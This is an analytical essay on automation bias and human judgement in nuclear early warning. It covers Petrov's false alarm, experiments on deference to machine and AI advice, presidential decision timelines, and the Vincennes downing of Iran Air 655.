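Petrov reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He may have remembered his doubts differently after three decades. By calling the alarm false, he made part of the leader's decision himself, because a commander can stand down on hearing "false" but may start preparing to retaliate on hearing "I can't tell." A warning system can't depend on operators reporting more certainty than they have, even if it is easy to approve of what Petrov did because he was right.

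### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

In the popular account, Stanislav Petrov overruled a machine that was wrong. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* calls him "the man who saved the world from nuclear war" and credits his decision with preventing a mistaken retaliation. Chatham House writes that the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war.

Podvig disagrees, although he thinks Petrov made a good and courageous call. He makes three arguments:

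1. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov couldn't have stopped it by staying silent.
2. At least three command centres stood above his: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false.
3. Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. On the strength of an alarm, the most the General Staff could do was issue a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate.

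Petrov's story gives the first argument some support. In a later account, he seems to have said that the General Staff called him for more information, which they would hardly have done if they hadn't seen the alarm.

The second is the weakest. Podvig may well be right, but other officers would have seen the same five missiles on their screens and had less time to think. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, they would also have had his report that it was real.

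The third matters most, because it would hold even if everyone above Petrov had believed the alarm. Chatham House partly agrees. It describes the Soviet posture as launch under attack rather than launch on warning, meaning that some missiles would be launched while others were already being destroyed. But it also says that war could very easily have followed, which is hard to reconcile with that posture. Podvig's emphasis has changed too. His earlier article with Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous".

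A preliminary command would still have been dangerous. American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire, and an American alert in response would have looked to leaders in Moscow like confirmation of an attack. Petrov may have prevented that, but he prevented a nuclear war only if those leaders would otherwise have abandoned their own procedure, and there is no evidence that they would have.

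Petrov's case shows that an officer can reject a machine's report even when the machine assigns it complete confidence and his colleagues are frightened, but not how often officers would. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's faults first-hand. Bruce Blair, who sometimes spoke with him, thought that nobody had trained him to tick boxes and treat a computer's assessment as final.

Even a complete account of that night could not show whether people can tell false alarms from true ones, because an officer who distrusts a new system will reject its false alarms but may also reject a true one. To find out, researchers have to observe people using a machine that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

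### Following a machine against the evidence

Since the 1990s, psychologists have divided the effects of automation bias into two errors. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. In attack warning, an officer might overlook missiles on the radar because no alarm has sounded. An error of commission happens when a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, an officer might report an attack because the computer does, even though the radar shows no missiles.

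Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do.

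The aid failed 12 times. It did not report six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed these 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

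On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so too much trust in its reliability probably doesn't explain their errors. Those who made more errors tended to say that the aid had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map, which suggests that they could stop checking these even while believing that the aid was fallible.

Students who had the aid also did better, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100, against 84 for those without it. But a student who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88, so human supervision added less than one correct response in 100. The students caught nearly half of the machine's 12 errors, but they also got about five events wrong where the machine was right.

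Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a test in which airline pilots did no better. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that there were five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

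Skitka's group also tested whether a second person would help, by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made just as many errors of both kinds. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect. Only one form of training reduced errors of commission. Students who had learned about the two errors, and how people come to make them, followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. They missed as many events that the aid did not announce as the other students did.

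### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After answering, most received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

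People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it.

The curve is less informative than it looks, because it counts all changed answers, whether the change was for better or worse, and because the participants were poor at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they got 53% right on average. That is barely better than chance, so they had little accuracy to lose by accepting the machine's answer, even if it was a guess.

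A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated good advice from bad. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 9% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. When only those rounds with wrong advice were counted, the estimated rates were about 18% and 8%, after adjusting for other differences.

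They think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. The cadets also identified aircraft far better during practice, getting 77% right against the public's 52%. The gap persisted after statistically adjusting for this, but the public had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets had also volunteered, for a small amount of course credit.

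Trials with doctors suggest that training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, this group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. If the errors affected only those three cases, the drop on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI.

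Expertise in the task itself does more to help people overrule a wrong machine, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

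| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In this research, the run of correct suggestions at the start comes closest to the situation of a warning crew, whose machine may work well for years before it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a machine therefore also makes people less prepared for its next mistake.

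The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they already viewed AI favourably.

Access to advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 310 people were given difficult questions that they could leave unanswered. People without AI withheld an answer 44% of the time, while those who could ask an AI withheld one much less often, although every answer it gave was wrong. This is a serious error for a warning crew, because "We can't tell yet" is sometimes the only accurate report, and it keeps the leader from treating a guess as a finding.

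Not every study finds that people defer to the machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary medical practice, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and took this as evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But they didn't plant errors, as the experimenters in Pakistan had, and when an assessment is correct, we can't tell from a doctor's note whether she checked it or simply accepted it.

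Researchers have also had some success helping doctors resist bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which again gave wrong advice on three. Half of them saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Such a rating is also useful only if the other models don't make the same mistake.

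### Ignoring an alarm that is true

The opposite error, ignoring a true alarm because earlier ones were false, gets less attention, although it could be just as harmful in attack warning. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect.

If only one alarm in 2,800 is true, an operator is right to doubt each new one. But she makes a mistake if she doubts the alarms more than their record warrants, or if she stops taking precautions that are worth taking even when an alarm is very unlikely to be true.

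Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found a different error. They gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students' response rates were about the same as the share of alarms that were true. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell which alarms are true. When 75% of alarms are true, a student who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a student who responds to all of them.

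Results from outside the laboratory conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different histories of false warnings. Tornadoes killed more people where false warnings had been more common. Where the share of warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher.

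In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for the same effect among American air traffic controllers. Nearly half the alerts about possible collisions were false. Yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one.

The two results are compatible if people's response to a warning depends on whether they can check it. A family at home can't see a tornado that is still 20 kilometres away, so it can judge the warning only by the reputation of the warnings in general. A controller can look at the tracks of both aircraft and judge each alert separately. The American warning crews of 1980 were more like the controllers, because they could check some of the sensors directly. After the first false alarm that June, they distrusted the display without giving up on the system. We don't know whether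 they would have recognised a real attack that week.

Kahn and colleagues report that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. In their experiment, both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably much too high. It is based on about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. Participants who were right from the start and kept their answer after receiving matching advice would then be counted as having rejected it.

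Which error people make also depends on whether they or the machine answers first. Participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer first, and people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. In Skitka's experiment the aid gave its answer first, and people followed it. An attack warning system also answers first, because the operator has no opinion about whether missiles are coming until she sees its output.

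### Was the Cold War record skill or luck?

After the false alarms of June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more of them. He argued that this was tolerable because "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". That month, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie also assured the Soviet ambassador that false signals created no danger of war, because human judgement came between a signal and any response.

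Scott Sagan, who examined these alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), disagreed. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false warnings were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, and that officials avoided examining those faults by blaming a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape. Each alarm that ended well strengthened their belief that the system was foolproof. Sagan drew on normal accident theory, which holds that failures in a complex system with closely connected parts will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. On this view, the alarms ended safely partly because they happened in calm conditions.

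Brown was right that people caught the errors on those nights, and they did it using evidence that the faulty computers hadn't processed. The laboratory results don't contradict him, because the conditions were different. Skitka's students were busy with a joystick and lost nothing by being wrong. The officers in 1980 had one question to answer, strong reason to get it right and a display full of impossible numbers.

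The record is too small to show that there was "no chance" of an irreversible step. None of the six Threat Assessment Conferences between 1977 and 1983 led to one, but that is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Adding the 147 lesser conferences about possible threats in 1979 and 1980 lowers the limit to about 2%, but crews were holding roughly 100 of those a year, so even 2% would mean two failures annually. The true rate was surely far lower, because several people at several posts would have had to fail together. That argument assumes that their errors were independent, and they may not have been. In Skitka's study, pairs of students watching the same machine made as many mistakes as students working alone.

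American safeguards also did not guard against Soviet errors. In June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own screens and respond to it, setting off a chain reaction. A defence official said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

The Soviet handling of Petrov's alarm fits Sagan's argument about blame. Petrov believed the investigators tried to make him the scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the satellites had gone into service too early. In 2004 he said decorating him would have meant blaming the people who developed the system.

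Luck also played a part, because Petrov was on duty that night only to cover for a colleague who was ill. How much this mattered depends on what the colleague would have reported and whether the higher command centres would have believed him.

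## How much time is there to decide, and what does haste do?

Petrov had to report before Soviet radars could have detected a real missile. How long an operator can wait for better evidence depends on the missile's flight time and how much of it other people need after she reports.

### From launch to impact

A Soviet land-based missile needed about half an hour to reach the missile fields in the central United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast could hit Washington in 5 to 10 minutes and the centre of the country in 8 to 15. These figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress.

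In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former launch officer for American land-based missiles, estimated when each step would happen if Russia fired its land-based missiles and the president wanted to launch the American ones before they were destroyed in their silos. The table compares his estimates with a rough timeline for a submarine attack on Washington. The submarine timeline uses Blair's pace for the human steps and the Office of Technology Assessment's radar and flight times, which come from its description of a warning system the country might build rather than the one it had.

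| Step | Land-based missile (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile aimed at Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning crews report their confidence | 4 | 4 |
| Staff connect the president and advisers | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 |
| A commander briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 9 to 10 |
| Radars detect the missile | 10 to 15 | about 5 |
| The president decides | by 17 | no time left |
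| The Pentagon sends the order and launch crews authenticate it | 17 to 22 | |
| American silo missiles leave | 22 to 27 | |
| First warheads land | 27 to 30 | 5 to 10 |

The warning crews have three minutes after the satellites' first detection to report no, medium or high confidence. If confidence is medium or high, staff call the president. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among those who would join the conference call. Blair writes that senior advisers have sometimes failed to join in time, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The head of US Strategic Command then has about a minute to describe the threat, explain the options and their consequences, and recommend an option.

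Radar evidence begins to arrive after that briefing. If the radars confirm the attack at minute 10, the president then has seven minutes to think, but only two if confirmation comes at minute 15.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, lists dual phenomenology, or confirmation by two kinds of sensor, among the current checks against false alarms. Blair's schedule is hard to reconcile with this check, because the two kinds of sensor can't agree before minute 10. Either the president first hears about the attack when only the satellites have reported it, or the conference starts later and the president has less time.

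Other estimates of the president's thinking time vary widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to recognise an attack and to launch, which leaves two or three minutes at best. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the upper limit at 20 minutes, but only for a leader who is in touch with the command posts almost from the start.

In the submarine attack, the briefing would end at about the moment the missile landed, or later. After the crews' first report, one to six minutes would remain for checking, and the president would have no time to think. But Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs, quoted by the National Security Archive, that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. That is possible only if the crews or the briefer work faster than Blair assumed, or if the president decides without a full briefing.

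The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that too few submarine missiles would be accurate enough to destroy the silos. Those missiles would probably have been aimed at command posts and leaders. The silo missiles would have survived for the full half hour, but everyone with the authority to launch them might have been dead.

Five of the alarms between 1978 and 1980 took about four, five, just under six, seven and, on 3 June 1980, 32 minutes to resolve. Blair's schedule leaves 13 minutes between the crews' report and the latest decision, so four of these five checks would have finished in time. Three would have finished in time after a submarine launch with a ten-minute flight, and none with a five-minute flight. The comparison is rough because some of these times run from the first alarm and others from the start of the telephone call.

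### The radar in Oregon

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre connected William Odom to a Threat Assessment Conference. The radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The missile was expected to land 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometres) off the Oregon coast.

The rules required a higher-level call known as NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered making the call but held off as the minutes passed and no second radar confirmed the track.

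Odom told Brzezinski later that day that it was "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Taken literally, NORAD's statement was about the equipment and not the likelihood that a missile was coming, but someone woken at four in the morning could easily confuse the two.

The predicted impact point was another reason for doubt, because it was 280 kilometres out at sea, where there is nothing to destroy. This wasn't proof, since an early prediction can be wrong by a long way. Odom doesn't mention it among the officers' reasons.

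Odom was satisfied with the telephone system. The White House switchboard alerted him even at the lowest level of warning, which happened two or three times a year, and could have put Brzezinski and Carter on the line instantly. A faster call would have given the president more time to decide but no more evidence. Odom wrote that they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made".

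Two days after the Oregon alarm, nobody knew what the radar had detected. The obvious explanation was an object falling out of orbit, because one had caused another high-confidence report, from PARCS, a few weeks before. But Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that further investigation had made this explanation look less probable, and that the software was supposed to tell falling objects from missiles. There was no evidence of a malfunction, and he thought the cause might remain uncertain indefinitely.

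Hart and Goldwater nevertheless named a falling rocket part as the cause a year later, and the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also attributes the alarm to a space object. Investigators may have found more evidence after Odom wrote, or they may have begun to treat their first guess as a finding.

The duty officer needed to know whether a missile was coming, whatever had caused the warning, and he found out by waiting a few minutes. A short flight leaves little time to check a warning, but it also shortens the wait to learn whether the warning is real, which helps only a country that can safely delay its response.

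### Which deadlines come from physics?

The time available to decide depends both on physics, which determines how long a missile flies and how high it must climb before a radar can detect it, and on policy, which determines what has to happen before it lands. In Blair's schedule, the president must decide by minute 17 only because the plan is to launch the silo missiles before the warheads arrive.

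Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can take as much time as he or she wants. They attribute most of the pressure to decide quickly to the silo missiles, because the United States can detect an attack on them, can't move them and can launch them quickly. Bombers can take off if they have enough warning, and submarines at sea are very hard to find. Blair himself doesn't expect American submarines to start firing until minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed.

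Some published time limits are stricter than they need to be. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, gives two minutes for launching land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, and concludes that warning and decision together can take at most 18 to 28 minutes. The 18-minute limit applies only if the submarines must also fire before the attack lands, which they don't need to do because they would probably survive it.

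Officials have disagreed for decades about whether to keep the option of launching early. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the physicist Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior official under President Reagan, condemned it in the Washington Post. Chambers and colleagues side with Garwin, arguing that an attacker is less likely to strike if it can't be sure of hitting the missiles before they leave their silos. They add that American policy is not to rely on launching on warning, and that a launch order is a possible but not the expected result of a conference.

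They also consider a massive launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely, partly because crews have caught every false alarm so far, though that record is too small to prove much. They worry more about a real war, in which leaders with only minutes to decide might misread the purpose of an enemy's strike and order a strike of their own with effects they didn't intend. They add that haste can also keep a president from trusting a correct assessment enough to act on it in time.

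If Podvig is right that Soviet forces would have waited for explosions, Petrov's commanders had more time to decide than their American counterparts, even though the missiles were just as fast. But even if a country waits, its bomber crews and leaders still have to get away before the warheads land.

Leaders who fear that an attack will kill them within ten minutes can also gain time by deciding beforehand. The Office of Technology Assessment described an arrangement in which the president chooses responses to particular kinds of warning data in advance, and the crews of airborne command posts carry them out unless the president intervenes. This would save the time otherwise spent on briefing and deliberation. But the warning crews' report would come close to triggering a launch by itself, since nobody would have to judge the particular attack before the missiles left.

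### Does a hurried operator rely more on the machine?

Haste might make an operator rely more on the machine, or it might only make her judgment worse. An experiment can distinguish these effects by comparing people's accuracy when the machine is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. If haste only worsens judgment, people will make more mistakes in both cases. If it makes them rely more on the machine, they will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong.

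*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 17 people watched a dark landscape in virtual reality, as if from a drone. Objects came into view one at a time, 50 in each eight-minute block, and participants had 2.5 seconds to say whether each was a target. An AI marked each object red or blue to give its opinion. In half the blocks it answered at once and was right 78% of the time. In the other half it took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. The researchers had told participants that the AI made mistakes and that they should judge for themselves.

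| | AI right | AI wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 87.1% correct | 50.2% correct | 36.9 points |
| Slow AI | 90.3% correct | 61.1% correct | 29.2 points |

Baker and colleagues' conclusion that the fast AI caused "blind compliance" is too strong. When the AI was wrong, participants were still correct half the time. There were only two possible answers, so they would never have been correct if they had followed it blindly.

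Suppose, as a simple model, that participants copied the AI's answer in some cases and judged the rest for themselves, equally well whether the AI was right or wrong. The difference between their accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong then equals the share of answers they copied, about 37% with the fast AI and 29% with the slow one. When they judged for themselves, they would have been correct about 80% of the time with the fast AI and 86% with the slow one. Under these assumptions, the fast AI made people rely on it more and judge somewhat worse.

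They copied the slow AI less, which is surprising because it was the more reliable of the two. The most likely reason is that they had already looked at the object and begun to form an opinion when the AI's advice arrived. They also had less time left to respond, so time to look before the advice seems to have mattered more than time to reconsider after it.

The researchers combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight. These teams were correct 74% of the time after wrong advice from the fast AI and 100% of the time after wrong advice from the slow one, because the fast AI had led more people to make the same mistake. Since the teams were simulated, their members couldn't discuss their answers or change each other's minds.

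The study is weak evidence about haste, mainly because the deadline was always 2.5 seconds. A direct test would keep the AI the same and vary the deadline. The AI's speed and accuracy also changed together, so the effect could come from either. The study had only seventeen participants, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the blocks differed in the AI's speed or in how demanding the task was.

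In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) base the worry about haste on an older psychological theory, Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic judgement and slower, deliberate thought. They argue that people under a tight deadline tend to accept the first option that comes to mind. A machine's recommendation is already in front of them, while evidence against it takes effort to find. Haste would therefore make people rely more on the machine as well as judge less well. But this argument comes from general psychology and doesn't show how large the effect would be in a warning crew.

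On present evidence, an early answer from a machine probably makes people rely on it more. It is less certain that a shorter deadline has the same effect. This matters for training, because an operator who only judges worse under time pressure needs practice at the task, while one who starts copying the machine needs a reason and an opportunity to look at the sensor data first.

### Does AI save time or use it up?

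Software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to decide. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that faster detection could "buy back time" and let leaders think more deliberately during a crisis. It might also make them less likely to rush into a strike over a false warning.

Blair's schedule suggests that even perfect software would save about four minutes out of thirty. It could shorten the three minutes in which crews assess the satellite data, and perhaps the minute of briefing. It couldn't shorten the wait for a rocket to rise or come above a radar's horizon, and most of the five minutes after the crews' report are spent finding the president and the advisers. Four more minutes would still be valuable to a president who, by Lewis's estimate, has two or three to decide.

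Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would get to keep these minutes, because someone has to check the AI's output. They give three reasons why checking would be slow:

- A high score in tests shows how often a system is right overall, but not whether it is right this time.
- AI systems can make mistakes that no person would make, so operators may not know what to look for.
- Operators often can't see why the system reached its conclusion.

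Checking an AI's output could take longer than the AI saved, leaving the president with less time than before. But crews already check every alarm, so only the additional checking should count against AI. An operator who confirms a launch by looking at the radar needs the same time whether a person or a program first noticed it. The president would lose the most time if the AI combined all the sensors into a single verdict, because crews would then have no independent reading to compare it with.

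Even if AI did save time, new weapons could offset the gain. Chambers and colleagues expect advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons to shorten the time for a response, because existing warning systems can't give timely notice of them. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. Using AI to assess launches faster wouldn't help if the sensors never detected them.

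Horowitz describes a less direct way AI could reduce the time to decide. It may speed up conventional war so much that a government fears losing before it can make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. The government might then adopt launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to use the weapons. Either policy would cut the time for judgement, even if every warning computer had become faster.

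People's expectations can rise along with the machine's speed. Amoroso and colleagues call the resulting shortage of time induced scarcity, as opposed to the inherent scarcity set by a missile's flight time. Their example is the Israeli military's reported use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza. According to anonymous sources quoted by +972 Magazine and Local Call, the number of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. Staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked, just to make sure the target was male.

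At 20 seconds each, reviewing 100 targets takes about 33 minutes. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from separate news reports and may not describe the same team. The reviewers had no approaching missile to set a deadline, so they could have taken ten minutes over each target if their commanders had accepted fewer targets or assigned more reviewers.

Time is only partly an inherent constraint in nuclear warning, although Amoroso and colleagues treat it as inherent, because much of the deadline comes from the plan to launch before impact. History also gives some reason to expect planners to use up any time gained. In the early 1960s, American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a land-based attack. Infrared satellites later raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes. By Blair's timeline, the steps from first detection to the departure of the last silo missile take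 26 minutes, so launch on warning became feasible only with the longer warning time. By the late 1970s, it was part of American war plans.

The extra minutes from the satellites could have given leaders more time to think, but they also made possible a policy that needed nearly all of that time. Another cause of the policy was planners' fear that the silos were becoming easier to destroy.

Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to decide between the hopeful and the pessimistic view of AI. He expects the outcome to depend mainly on how confident a country is that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. A confident government has little reason to take risks with AI in exchange for speed, but one that fears losing its whole arsenal has a strong reason to. The same fear would push it to use any minutes it gained to launch sooner.

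## How have air defence crews fired on the wrong target?

Air defence crews have fired on the wrong target when nobody corrected their mistakes in time. The nuclear record has no equivalent, because no leader has ever launched nuclear weapons on a false alarm. Air defence units divide work between people and machines much as missile warning units do. After the firings, official investigators compared what the machines displayed with what the crews believed, in one case almost second by second.

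### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links a radar to computers, displays and missiles. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's Aegis data tapes.

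| | On the tapes | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Civilian, throughout the flight | Military, the code of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Altitude when the captain fired | About 12,000 feet and climbing | 6,000 to 8,000 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| Route | Inside its civilian air corridor | Turning off its route to attack |

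Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The mistaken identity began when an operator saw a military code on a small console separate from the main displays and announced an F-14. He had pointed the console's query at Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and the console didn't follow a moving aircraft automatically, so he may have picked up a fighter on the ground after the Airbus had left. The main system never recorded that code for the Airbus, but another crew member soon labelled its symbol "F-14" on the large screen.

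The same operator had checked the airline timetable, but it didn't help because Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. An F-14 had started a patrol from the same airfield at about that hour on each of the two previous mornings, so the aircraft could plausibly have been either a late airliner or an early fighter. The civilian code wasn't conclusive either, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes transmitted one.

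Altitude was better evidence, and Fogarty called it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. But in the last half minute before the captain fired, a petty officer repeatedly reported over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that he was so sure he was watching an attack that he perceived what he expected an attack to look like. The captain's air warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at his own console. The captain was relying on a large screen that couldn't display altitude.

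The tapes also suggest that a reused track number could explain some of the early confusion behind the wrong figures. Aegis first gave the Airbus the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, which another ship was using for the aircraft. A British ship later used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. One operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to what two of the crew remembered. But 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds later, before the petty officer began reporting a descent, so the reused number could not explain his reports.

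The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide whether to fire. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) away, but held off. He was also fighting the gunboats, and one of his ship's guns had jammed. When an officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

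Meanwhile the ship was sending warnings, and the crew took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. But about half of the warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners weren't expected to answer, and none made clear which aircraft it was meant for. A fighter would probably have ignored them, but an airliner might have too, so the silence was weak evidence of an attack.

Rogers turned the firing key seven minutes after the radar first detected the Airbus. Two missiles destroyed it eight nautical miles from the ship and killed all 290 people on board.

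### Did the false report of a descent matter?

The two senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent had mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still unidentified, silent and heading for the ship, and could have attacked from its true altitude. Crowe also thought the military code had made little difference, because the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft from that airfield as hostile anyway. The standing instruction was to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

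The timing fits both views. Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away and fired soon after hearing that it was descending, but by then it was also close enough to launch a missile at him. He testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many.

Another American ship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same Airbus. Its captain judged it no threat, partly because it wasn't going to pass close to his ship and was giving off no radar signals, and some of his crew identified it as an airliner. The Vincennes crew could have reached the same conclusion from their data, but they were under attack and the aircraft was coming towards them.

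Crowe's first public account of the incident repeated several of the crew's errors. He said the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. If the tapes hadn't survived, the crew's version might have remained the official one.

Crowe concluded that Rogers, given what he believed, had no other prudent choice. Nobody faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

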